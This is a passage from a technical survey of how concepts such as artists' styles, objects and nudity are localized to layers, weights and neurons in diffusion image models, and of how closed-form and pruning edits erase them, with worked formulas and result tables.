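LocoGen's layer numbers are much more likely to refer to whole layers than to matrices. Counted as whole layers, its style layer (45) falls in the group that both other experiments connect with style, and its object layer (15) falls in a group that they connect with content and layout. Counted as matrices, the style layer would fall in the content group. If whole layers are numbered from 1, 15 and 45 are the first layers of their groups. Numbering from 0 would shift each by one place, but each would stay in its group.

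On the same reading, layer 8 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is in the first up-block with cross-attention, whether the count starts from 0 or 1. The layers that control style are therefore in similar positions in both models, shortly after the U-Net begins to enlarge the latent. Layer 6 is the cross-attention layer in the mid-block if the count starts from 0, or the last one in the down-blocks if it starts from 1.

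Block names are safer to use than block numbers. Wang and colleagues describe their two groups as the fourth and sixth of eleven, but the names they give correspond to the fourth and seventh. The sixth is `up_blocks.0.attentions.0`, which the B-LoRA test links to content, so relying on the number could lead to editing the wrong layers.

### How well the SD-XL results agree

The three experiments agree on style more closely than one might expect from such different methods. They are not fully independent, because Wang and colleagues say the B-LoRA result inspired them. But Wang and colleagues looked at all the groups and used images instead of text as input, so they could have found a different result.

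"Style" meant different things in these tests, however. LocoGen used named painters, the B-LoRA test used colour, and InstantStyle used whatever a reference picture passes on. Wang and colleagues point out that style has no unified definition and that people disagree on whether it includes layout. Colour is a rather poor stand-in for a painter, since a model could lose Van Gogh's blues and yellows and keep the brushwork. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, causal tracing found a self-attention layer that was causal for named styles but not for colour.

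The evidence for objects is less consistent. LocoGen's paper gives layer 15, while its poster shows R2D2 disappearing after a swap at layer 45. Both could be right, because R2D2 is a particular combination of white, blue and metal as well as a shape, and InstantStyle places colour and material in the group that starts at layer 45. The B-LoRA test found two content groups with the mid-block between them. LocoGen returns a single window of adjacent layers, so it could have returned both groups only if that window had also included the whole mid-block.

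Later work suggests that groups of ten layers are too coarse for some purposes. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) found that B-LoRA's division between subject and style failed to recover a subject's ordinary appearance from a stylized picture. Using more blocks and dividing the up-blocks more finely between subject and style improved the detail. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) splits content further, into the main subject and the background. It swaps "woman" for "man" in one test and "plain background" for "complex background" in another. Each test compares a swap in one block with a swap in all the others.

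Comparing a prompt swap in one block with a swap in all the others is a useful addition to LocoGen. The first swap shows whether the concept depends on that block, and the second shows whether the block can produce the concept without the others. A block that passes both tests is a much better candidate for controlling the concept than one where the swap only lowers the score a little more than it does in neighbouring blocks.

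Some kinds of content may be easier to localize than style. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) studied text inside images, such as the lettering on a sign. Using activation patching, which copies a layer's activations from one run into another, they found that less than 1% of the parameters, all in attention layers, influence the content of the text. The result covers both ordinary cross-attention and the joint attention of diffusion transformers.

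### Scoring the blocks of a diffusion transformer

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei et al., 2025) extended localization to the transformer models PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. PixArt-α and SANA still have separate cross-attention layers, unlike FLUX.

Their method does not start by swapping prompts. It first measures how much the words that name the concept add to the image in each block, a quantity called the *attention contribution*. An attention layer runs several attention computations, or heads, side by side, and an output matrix $W_O$ combines their results. For head $h$, let $a^{(h)}_{pi}$ be the attention that image position $p$ pays to text token $i$, and $v^{(h)}_i$ the token's value vector. The token's contribution at that position is the length of the vector it adds to the image representation:

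$$\mathrm{cont}_{pi} = \Bigl\lVert \sum_h a^{(h)}_{pi}\, W_O^{(h)} v^{(h)}_i \Bigr\rVert$$

Attention alone would be a misleading measure of a token's contribution, which also depends on the length of its value vector after the output matrix. With a single attention head, a token that receives 60% of the attention and has a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, while a token that receives 20% and has a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8.

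To score a block for Van Gogh, the researchers generate pictures from several prompts that name him, using several random seeds for each prompt, and average the contribution of the tokens "Van Gogh" across these pictures. They average because a single prompt might pair his name with an unusual subject, and a single seed might produce an unusual layout. They then rank the blocks and select the top $K$, which they call dominant.

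Ranking the blocks by score takes much less compute than testing combinations, since each picture gives a score for every block at once. PixArt-α has 28 blocks, so there are 20,475 ways to choose four of them, and the ranking picks four without testing any of these combinations. The chosen blocks can be anywhere in the network, whereas LocoGen is restricted to adjacent layers.

But a large contribution doesn't prove that a block matters for the concept. The vector that "Van Gogh" adds may mostly encode that the image is a painting, or later blocks may cancel it. Lengths may also not be comparable across blocks, because if the running state grows through the network, a vector of length 0.8 changes it proportionally less in a late block than in an early one. The score also counts only the tokens that name the concept, so it misses any information about the painter that a text encoder such as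 T5 can put into the vector for "house".

Zarei and colleagues use a prompt swap to check the blocks they select by contribution score. They give the top $K$ blocks a version of the prompt without the concept, give all the other blocks the original prompt, and see whether the concept disappears from the image. This tests only the selected blocks, so it doesn't show whether another set of the same size would have removed the concept more thoroughly.

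In PixArt-α, the swap is as simple as in a U-Net because every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt embeddings. In FLUX, the text representation changes from block to block, so each block's replacement must come from the same block in a second run with the neutral prompt. That replacement also contains some information about the image being generated in the second run, so the swap may change more than the wording.

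### Styles, people and animals in three transformers

The researchers assembled a set of prompts called LocK for these tests, covering six categories: artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, famous places, animals and safety-related content. These are closer to what people want to erase than the forks and laptops used in the tracing experiments. The celebrity category also tests faces by name, unlike LocoGen's prompts about monarchs and presidents.

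In all three models, withholding the concept from the selected blocks could remove it from the picture. But the blocks differed between models and between categories, so the blocks found for celebrities in PixArt-α can't be reused in FLUX, or even for animals in PixArt-α. Animal concepts in FLUX were spread particularly widely, with no small group of blocks dominating. This may be because an animal has a shape, a texture and a typical setting, which different blocks may handle, while a painter's style has less to do with shape.

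The results for artists in PixArt-α are the most informative for erasure. Four of the 28 blocks were enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists, but Van Gogh's needed about 12. Van Gogh is also the most common example in papers on concept erasure, including LocoGen's. If other models resemble PixArt-α, results for him may make styles in general look harder to localize than they are. He needs so many more layers than a typical painter that a method tuned on either would choose the wrong number for the other.

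It is unclear why he is different. His paintings, and pictures that imitate them, are probably very common in the training data, and a model trained on many examples of a style may learn to produce it in more layers. Counting how often each artist appears in the training captions could show whether this is right.

In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used prompt swapping alone to study FLUX, which has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. They ran two prompts in parallel, saved the text representation at each block, and inserted the second prompt's representations into chosen blocks of a third run that otherwise followed the first prompt. The prompts named different objects in one set of tests and different colours in the other. Each set had ten groups of prompts and ten seeds, making 100 pictures. They used an object detector to check whether the new object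 had appeared, and a vision-language model to check for the new colour.

| Blocks that received the second prompt | New object appeared | New colour appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 (all double-stream) | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 (all single-stream) | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

There is a sharp division between the blocks that control objects and those that control colours. Ten blocks determined which object appeared, even though the 28 blocks after them still received the original object's name. The object is apparently fixed by block 30, and the later blocks determine its colour.

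The zeros in the first row show that the double-stream blocks cannot change the outcome when all the later blocks use the other prompt, but not that the double-stream blocks have no effect. The text representation that Yang and colleagues inserted at block 20 had already passed through 19 double-stream blocks in its own run, so some of the effect attributed to the single-stream blocks in the table may come from those earlier blocks.

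The boundary at block 30 is also less exact than it appears in the table. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the single-stream blocks to get one LoRA for content and one for style. When they loaded only the content LoRA, the subject often lost its identity or structure. Adding the LoRAs of blocks 30, 31 and 32 preserved the subject better but brought in more and more of the original style. They treat blocks 30 and 31 as a transition where content and style overlap. This matters for erasing a character or celebrity because a recognisable identity seems to depend partly on blocks that also carry style.

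The finding that a ten-block range controls objects completely may be compatible with the finding that animals are diffuse in FLUX, because the experiments tested different things. Yang and colleagues gave whole ranges of blocks a prompt naming a different object, while Zarei and colleagues withheld the animal's name and looked for a small number of dominant blocks. Turning a cat into a dog may be easier than preventing the model from drawing a cat, particularly if blocks outside the swapped group still receive the word "cat".

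### How many layers to select

With both LocoGen and the attention contribution method, the user must choose how many layers to select, by setting a window size $m$ for LocoGen or a number of blocks $K$ for the contribution method. If the value is too small, part of the concept remains, as it would for Van Gogh in PixArt-α with four blocks. If it is too large, the selection covers nearly the whole model and localization offers little benefit.

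One could increase $K$ for each concept until the prompt swap removes it. Each increase adds the next-ranked block to the set, so PixArt-α would need at most 28 swaps per prompt and seed. But someone must still decide when the concept is gone. An automatic score needs a cut-off, which is as hard to choose here as in causal tracing. The right $K$ could also differ between prompts, as the located layers do in DeepFloyd.

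The scores are of limited help in choosing $K$, the number of blocks to select. If four blocks had high contributions and the other 24 had almost none, the gap would suggest stopping at four. A diffuse concept, such as an animal in FLUX, has no such gap, so any choice of $K$ is partly arbitrary. For unlearning, Zarei and colleagues fine-tune only the selected blocks, so $K$ also determines how much of the model an eraser can change.

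## Locating single weights and neurons instead of layers

One layer of Stable Diffusion can have millions of weights, and choosing a layer to edit means choosing all of them. If only a few matter for Van Gogh's style, changing the others could harm unrelated images without helping to erase the style. Several methods therefore score single weights, or single *neurons* (individual numbers in a layer's output), and alter only those with the highest scores.

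Using causal tracing, Basu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that knowledge of a concept is distributed across the U-Net. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) concluded that it is localized. These conclusions seem contradictory but can both be right, because the first is about layers and the second is about weights.

### Few weights or few layers

A concept is *sparse* if it depends on a small share of the model's weights, and *concentrated* if those weights are in a small share of its layers. For example, in a model with ten layers of 1,000 weights each, ten weights might produce Van Gogh's style. The style is sparse wherever those weights are, because they make up only 0.1% of the model's weights. It is concentrated if all ten are in one layer, but not if each layer has one. A style that depended on all 1,000 weights in a single layer would be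 concentrated but not very sparse.

Causal tracing restores whole layers, so it can only show whether a concept is concentrated in a few layers. CAD (Component Attribution for Diffusion Model), a method from Nguyen and colleagues, removes single weights and shows whether a concept is sparse, meaning that it depends on few weights. A concept that depended on one weight in every layer would look distributed under causal tracing but localized under CAD.

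If a concept depends on only a few weights but they are spread over many layers, choosing layers helps little, because every layer left unedited keeps some of the important weights. Basu and colleagues reasoned similarly about objects in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where several layers could each restore the object, so an editor would have to change all of them. If a concept is concentrated in a few layers but uses most of their weights, choosing layers is enough and scoring single weights adds little.

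### How CAD scores a weight

CAD estimates how a concept would change if someone set a weight to zero. Let $J(c, w)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $w$ produces the concept $c$. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the effects of removing weights add up:

$$J(c, \tilde w) \approx b_c + \sum_i \alpha_{c,i}\, m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if weight $i$ keeps its value and 0 if it is set to zero, and $b_c$ is a constant. The coefficient $\alpha_{c,i}$ is the amount by which $J$ falls when weight $i$ is set to zero. This linear model leaves out interactions between weights, so it cannot describe two weights that can each produce the concept alone.

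One way to find the coefficients is to remove many random sets of weights, measure $J$ each time and fit a regression. Earlier work on image classifiers and language models used 100,000 to 200,000 such measurements to examine a single prediction. This would take far too long with a diffusion model, which needs many steps for each picture. CAD instead uses a first-order estimate:

$$\alpha_{c,i} \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

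The derivative is the rate at which $J$ changes with the weight, and $w_i$ is the distance from the weight's current value to zero. One forward and one backward pass compute the scores of all weights.

For erasure, $J$ is the squared distance between two noise predictions, one for the concept and one for a base prompt $c_b$, such as an empty one:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert\, \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_w(z_t, c_b, t)] - \epsilon_w(z_t, c, t) \,\bigr\rVert^2$$

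Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between these predictions, so guidance has little to amplify when $J$ is small. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds the base prediction constant during differentiation.

Suppose the prediction is a single number, 3 for "parachute" and 1 for the empty prompt, so that $J = (3-1)^2 = 4$. A weight $w$ with input $x$ adds $wx$ to the parachute prediction. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $w$ is $2(3-1)x = 4x$, and the score is $4wx$.

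| Removed | $w$ | $x$ | Score (predicted fall in $J$) | New prediction | Actual fall in $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| B | −0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 3.2 | −0.84 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.11 |
| A and C | – | – | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.56 |

The score is close to the actual effect for one small removal but less accurate for removing A and C together, so CAD works best when it removes very little. Weight B has a negative score because removing it moves the prediction further from the empty-prompt prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found weights with positive and negative scores in Stable Diffusion. Removing those with the most negative scores for "cassette player" raised the share of recognisable cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6%.

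Because of the stop-gradient operator, CAD can select weights that the model uses for pictures in general, and removing those weights damages images unrelated to the erased concept. For example, if A also added 0.5 to the empty-prompt prediction, removing A would lower both predictions and leave the gap at 2, but A's score would still be 2.0.

To test the estimate, the researchers removed small random sets of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4 1,000 times and found a good correlation between predicted and actual changes in $J$. This only partly supports the estimate, because an eraser removes the highest-scoring weights, and errors may be larger for those than for random ones.

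CAD-Erase, the erasure method built on these scores, generates pictures of the concept, uses them to score the weights, and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. It needs no training and took 66 seconds per object, compared with about 95 minutes for ESD and 9 seconds for UCE.

### What the removals did

Nguyen and colleagues erased ten everyday classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, by removing 0.1% of the weights. They used the same kind of classifier test as the UCE paper, with 500 pictures per class. The table shows their results averaged over the ten erasures. RECE is an erasure method that further edits a model already edited with UCE.

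| Method | Erased class recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| CAD-Erase | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| ESD | 0.7% | 51.2% |
| UCE | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| RECE | 0.1% | 77.8% |

Removing one weight in a thousand was enough to make a class almost disappear, which is good evidence that these concepts are sparse. But the other classes lost seven percentage points, so some of the removed weights also contributed to them. RECE erased more and did less damage without scoring any weights. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, CAD-Erase preserved other classes better than UCE or RECE (78.9%, against 73.0% and 67.9%), although 38% of its pictures for "church" still showed a recognisable church.

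CAD-Erase did best on nudity. The researchers removed the top 0.075% of weights for the prompt "naked" and ran about 4,700 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Detections of exposed body parts fell from 798 to 43, compared with 62 for ConceptPrune, 88 for ESD, 98 for RECE and 229 for UCE. The CLIP score on COCO captions hardly changed. Removing at most 0.03% of the weights cut detections from 748 to 95 in SD-XL and from 514 to 157 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a diffusion transformer, so the approach also works on that architecture, though less completely.

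Painters' styles were harder to separate. The researchers used LPIPS to measure how much the edited model's pictures differed from the original model's. Erasing Andy Warhol's style changed pictures in that style by 0.208 and pictures in four other artists' styles by only 0.056. For Caravaggio, the figures were 0.243 and 0.138. Removing Rembrandt's style could also affect Caravaggio's, and the researchers suggest that some weights affect both styles. But LPIPS registers any visible change, so these numbers don't measure how much of a style was removed.

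Attacks on the erased models also limit what one can conclude. UnlearnDiff, an attack that searches for prompts that bring an erased concept back, succeeded in 56% of attempts for parachutes, 48% for churches and 68% for nudity. Nguyen and colleagues count these results as support for localization, because most of the other erasers did worse. But an attack that succeeds half the time means that much of the knowledge is still in the model, since no prompt could bring back a concept that had been completely removed. The removed weights seem to be necessary for drawing a parachute from an ordinary prompt, but not from a prompt found by the attack.

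### Where the removed weights were

In each linear layer, CAD-Erase removes at most a fixed percentage of the positive weights in every row of the weight matrix, rather than ranking all of the model's weights together. This spreads the removed weights over many layers, so the experiments don't show whether a concept is concentrated in a few of them. A simple test would be to remove the selected weights from only half of the layers. If the concept disappeared just as completely, removing weights from the other half would be unnecessary.

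The appendix does compare types of layer. The researchers repeated the ten object erasures while removing weights from only one type at a time:

| Weights removed from | Erased class recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

The feed-forward results match CAD-Erase's main results exactly for every class. The main experiment therefore probably removed weights only from feed-forward layers, although the paper describes the procedure for every linear layer. If so, the evidence that objects depend on few weights comes from the type of layer where removal worked best. Removal was much less clean in other types of layer.

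Cross-attention did badly here, but UCE and RECE, which also edit cross-attention, did well in the previous table. The kind of edit probably explains the difference. Zeroing a weight removes it for every prompt, whereas UCE calculates new key and value matrices that change the response to "parachute" and keep the response to other words nearly the same. So the result shows that many concepts share the cross-attention weights, but it doesn't show that cross-attention is a bad place for every kind of edit.

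### ConceptPrune and SalUn

CAD was not the first method to select weights for erasure. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, adapted a score from research on shrinking language models. They looked at the second weight matrix of each of the 16 feed-forward layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The score of a weight is its size multiplied by the strength of its input over a set of prompts:

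$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j \rVert_2$$

They computed each weight's score once for prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and once for plain prompts such as "a cat". They selected a weight at a given denoising step if its score for the Van Gogh prompts was in the top few percent of its row and higher than its score for the plain prompts. They then set to zero every weight selected in any of the first steps, usually the first ten of 50. These weights made up about 0.12% of the model.

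The score needs no gradients, but it doesn't measure a weight's effect on the generated image. A large weight with a strong input can score highly even if later layers cancel its contribution.

Chavhan and colleagues reported that the classifier recognised erased objects in 1.8% of pictures and other objects in 80.4%. Nguyen and colleagues later measured much worse results for the same ten classes, 13.3% and 66.0%. One likely reason is a setting that the ConceptPrune paper does not describe, which determines how many of the early steps must select a weight before the method removes it. Nguyen and colleagues required half of the steps, a stricter rule than the paper's, which requires only one. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5. Because the two papers' results differ so much, small differences between erasers within either paper are weak evidence that one eraser is better than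 another.

SalUn uses the gradient alone. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, computed the gradient of a forgetting loss $\ell_f$ on examples of the concept and marked every weight for which it was large:

$$m_i = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \left|\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial w_i}\right| \ge \gamma, \qquad m_i = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

They set $\gamma$ to the median, which selects half of the weights. They then fine-tuned that half so that the concept's name produced something else, while also training on other images so that the model could still generate them.

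In the worked example, the derivative is 4 for weight A and 12 for weight C, so ranking by gradient puts C first. CAD puts A first because C is already close to zero and removing it changes less. The gradient is a reasonable guide for SalUn, since fine-tuning can move C to any value. But a large gradient means that changing the weight would affect the concept, not that the concept currently depends on it.

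The SalUn paper also includes a control that helps judge localization. In a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, Fan and colleagues erased airplanes once with SalUn's mask and once with a random mask. With the random mask, some "airplane" pictures became noise and several other classes lost quality. The selection therefore made a difference in that model, although the comparison rests on example pictures.

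### Neurons inside located layers

In their 2024 paper, Basu and colleagues used LocoGen to find two adjacent cross-attention layers that control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, then looked for sparsity inside them. The key and value matrices in these layers each produce 1,280 numbers per token, and the paper counts each number as a neuron. Each of these neurons depends on a whole column of weights, whereas ConceptPrune uses "weight neuron" for a single weight.

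The researchers collected prompts that named an artist and prompts without a particular style, and took the embedding of the last subject token from each. For every neuron they computed a *z-score*, the difference between its average values in the two groups relative to its normal variation. Suppose one neuron averages 2.0 with Van Gogh's name and 1.0 without it, and normally varies by 0.1, while another averages 5.0 and 3.0 and normally varies by 4. The first is a much better indicator of his name, even though its average changed less. They ranked the neurons by absolute z-score and set the top ones to zero during generation.

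Dropping 50 of the 1,280 neurons weakened the style, and dropping 100 weakened it further but also lowered image quality. The CLIP score fell for several artists, including Van Gogh, Monet and Salvador Dalí. Style in this model thus seems to be concentrated in a few cross-attention layers and, to some extent, in relatively few neurons within them. But 100 neurons are almost 8% of the total, a much larger share than CAD removes.

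The z-score also shows only that a neuron responds to the artist's name. Some of the selected neurons may respond to any mention of a painter, and dropping them affects every prompt. This would explain the loss of quality, which Basu and colleagues attribute to neurons that also carry other visual information. Dropping 100 random neurons in the same layers would show how much of the effect comes from the ranking.

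### How weight selection compares with newer erasers

The results for ConceptPrune and SalUn above come from 2023 and 2024. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, compared both with newer erasers on nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects. The table shows the average share of pictures without the concept and the CLIP score on ordinary captions.

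| Method | SD 1.4: concept absent | SD 1.4: CLIP score | SD 3: concept absent | SD 3: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 14.2% | 25.75 | 31.4% | 25.37 |
| ConceptPrune | 88.2% | 25.56 | 97.8% | 15.16 |
| SalUn | 86.7% | 25.50 | 92.8% | 25.82 |
| ESD | 86.0% | 24.99 | 95.8% | 21.36 |
| UCE | 68.7% | 25.65 | 35.1% | 25.36 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConceptPrune and SalUn ranked eighth and ninth of 16 methods for erasure. The seven methods that ranked higher all had lower CLIP scores, so the two older methods still offer a reasonable compromise on this model. On Stable Diffusion 3, ConceptPrune erased the most of all 12 methods but ruined the model, as its CLIP score shows, while SalUn had the highest CLIP score and ranked fifth for erasure. Li and colleagues had to adapt both methods to Stable Diffusion 3 themselves, so their settings may be partly responsible for ConceptPrune's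 failure. The comparison does not include CAD.

The number of weights an eraser changes turned out to be a poor guide to its success. When erasing parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConceptPrune changed 0.99 million weights in 16 linear modules, or 0.09% of the model. SalUn changed 430 million in 184 modules, about 40%. Their average results on that model were nearly the same. A concept may be sparse enough to remove with very few changes, but an eraser that fine-tunes half the U-Net can do equally well if its training also protects other content. (The researchers' own method, CeFlune, fine-tunes a few whole modules instead of scattered weights.)

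A small edit can also do a lot of damage to similar concepts. Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and tested five other artists. For those artists, a classifier failed to find the requested style in 6.2% of the unedited model's pictures. After ConceptPrune this rose to 39.2%, even though Van Gogh's style was still present in about a quarter of the pictures that requested it. Unrelated objects were almost unaffected. These results fit the overlap that CAD found between Rembrandt and Caravaggio, and suggest that many of the weights selected for one painter are used for painting in general.

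Erasing several concepts at once makes such shared weights easier to find. In *Forget-It-All*, Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) scored weights by a method related to ConceptPrune's and built a separate mask for each concept. Removing every weight that appeared in any mask severely reduced picture quality, because a small group of weights responded to most or all of the concepts. They therefore kept any weight that appeared in at least a set share of the masks. With ten concepts and a threshold of 60%, for example, a weight selected for six or more would stay. The final method removed under 0.3% of the weights and, in their tests, erased several concepts more reliably than earlier methods. Scoring weights for Van Gogh alone cannot separate weights for his brushwork from weights for paintings in general, since both may score highly.

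## Closed-form edits at the located layers

A closed-form edit recalculates a weight matrix instead of setting weights to zero. The new matrix maps "Van Gogh" to the output the old one produced for "painting", and its other outputs change as little as possible. Basu and colleagues built one such edit on each of their localization results. Diff-QuickFix (2023) changes the text encoder layer they found by causal tracing, and LocoEdit (2024) changes the cross-attention layers they found by prompt swapping.

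### The formula behind Diff-QuickFix

The first self-attention layer of the CLIP text encoder has four weight matrices. Three compute the attention queries, keys and values, and the fourth, $W_{\text{out}}$, multiplies the attention result before the layer adds it to the token's running state. Diff-QuickFix changes only $W_{\text{out}}$. Since this matrix only multiplies a vector, finding a better one is a linear regression problem, whereas the softmax in attention leaves no simple formula for the weights that would produce a desired output. Basu and colleagues note that most of the causal layers in the U-Net contain nonlinearities, which rule out a closed-form edit.

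To erase Van Gogh's style, the user supplies pairs of captions, one with the concept and one with its replacement. For pair $i$, the vector $k_i$ is what reaches $W_{\text{out}}$ at the last subject token ("Gogh") of the first caption. The vector $v_i$ is what the original matrix $W'$ outputs for the second caption. The paper calls these the key and the value, but they are not attention keys and values. They are simply an input and the output it should now produce. The new matrix $W$ minimizes

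$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when "Van Gogh" produces the output for "painting". The second penalizes any departure from the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. This is ridge regression, except that the penalty pulls the weights towards their old values instead of towards zero. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

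$$\sum_i (W k_i - v_i)\,k_i^\top + \lambda (W - W') = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the edit:

$$W = \Bigl(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

With a single pair, this simplifies to a form that is easier to interpret:

$$W = W' + \frac{(v - W'k)\,k^\top}{\lambda + \lVert k \rVert^2}$$

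For any input $x$, the output therefore moves in the direction $v - W'k$, from Van Gogh towards painting. The distance depends on $k \cdot x$, the overlap between $x$ and the input for Van Gogh.

### A worked example

Take two dimensions, with $W' = I$, $k = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

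The input $(1, 0)$ now gives $(0.09, 0.91)$, close to the target $(0, 1)$. The input $(0, 1)$, which is orthogonal to $k$, still gives $(0, 1)$. But $(0.8, 0.6)$, which might stand for Monet, used to give $(0.8, 0.6)$ and now gives $(0.07, 1.33)$. This collateral damage happens because the Monet vector overlaps with the one for Van Gogh.

A larger $\lambda$ weakens the whole edit but does not solve the problem, because the output for $(0.8, 0.6)$ always moves 80% as far as the output for $(1, 0)$.

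UCE, the closed-form eraser that edits all the cross-attention layers, deals with this by adding pairs that map each concept it should preserve to its old output. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) proves that a preserved concept's output can still change, because least squares minimizes the total error and need not fit every pair. The paper proposes a stricter edit that allows only changes with no effect on the preserved vectors (changes in their *null space*). The table shows both remedies applied to the example, with the same $\lambda$ for the first.

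| Input | Original output | Diff-QuickFix formula | With a pair to preserve (0.8, 0.6) | Null-space edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), to erase | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.19, 0.81) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.07, 1.33) | (0.66, 0.74) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1), unrelated | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.84, 0.16) | (1.33, −0.33) |

Both remedies protect the similar concept but now disturb the unrelated one, which was not on the list of concepts to preserve. The two-dimensional example exaggerates this effect, since real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and give an edit far more room to avoid other concepts. Users still have to choose carefully which concepts to preserve.

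In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ten objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the null-space edit left the erased object recognisable in 0.8% of pictures, compared with 7.8% for UCE. Recognition of the other objects fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. The null-space edit still reduced recognition of these objects because the vectors that reach the edited layers also encode each token's position and the words around it, so they differ slightly from the vectors the edit protects.

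### What Diff-QuickFix removed

Diff-QuickFix takes under a second, and Basu and colleagues report that it is about 1,000 times faster than fine-tuned erasers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, its CLIP scores for erased styles and objects were comparable to those of ESD and Concept Ablation, the main fine-tuned erasers of the time. Applying the same edit to the encoder's other self-attention layers did not remove the concepts.

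Tracing restored the layer's clean output while the word embedding stayed noisy. The edit instead changes only the layer's output, while the clean embedding of "Gogh" still passes the layer on the residual path. The style disappears anyway, so the later blocks seem unable to produce it from the word embedding without the layer's original output.

The results are clearest for facts, such as who the US president is. The CLIP score between the images and the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the score for the correct answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The two scores nearly swapped, so the replacement was close to complete. Scores for styles are harder to interpret because they lack this comparison between two answers. When the researchers removed 50 artists at once, the average score for the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21, but a general loss of image quality could explain part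 of this drop.

They also removed ten concepts together (five painters and five characters or animals) and got scores similar to those for single edits. Single edits left the scores for the other nine concepts essentially unchanged, including Monet's after Van Gogh was removed. The worked example suggests that two painters should interfere more than this, so either their vectors overlap little at this layer or the CLIP score doesn't detect the damage.

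The edit also removed Van Gogh's style from some prompts that did not name him correctly, such as "van gog" and a description of a Dutch artist with one ear. However, "Starry night painting" still produced the style. This prompt shares no words with "Van Gogh", so the edit hardly affects it, as with the orthogonal input in the formula. The same property that preserves unrelated concepts therefore lets some prompts produce the erased concept without naming it. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about Paris scenery still showed the tower, because the U-Net can still generate everything it could before the edit.

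Later tests on the early Stable Diffusion models gave good results for styles and objects but not for nudity. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tested Diff-QuickFix on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of painting styles and objects that uses a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. A classifier failed to find the erased style in 96.4% of pictures and still recognised other styles in 93.9%. For objects, the figures were 94.0% and 98.4%.

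When Lee and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images with nudity fell from 17.8% to 2.0% on I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. But the CLIP score on COCO captions also fell, from 0.315 to 0.289, a much larger drop than with ESD, which scored 0.313. They argue that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object and depends on a combination of cues, such as posture and exposed skin. Overlap between vectors may be another reason, since their target terms included "bare", "exposed" and "stripped", which have many innocent uses.

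### LocoEdit

LocoEdit applies the same regression to the key and value matrices of the located cross-attention layers. The input is now the prompt embedding itself, again at the last subject token. Basu and colleagues stack the embeddings of the original prompts as the rows of a matrix $X_{\text{orig}}$ and those of the target prompts, which omit the concept, as the rows of $X_{\text{target}}$. With $\hat W$ for the old key matrix, the new one minimizes

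$$\lVert X_{\text{orig}} W - X_{\text{target}} \hat W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - \hat W \rVert^2$$

and the solution is

$$W = (X_{\text{orig}}^\top X_{\text{orig}} + \lambda I)^{-1}(X_{\text{orig}}^\top Y_{\text{target}} + \lambda \hat W), \qquad Y_{\text{target}} = X_{\text{target}} \hat W$$

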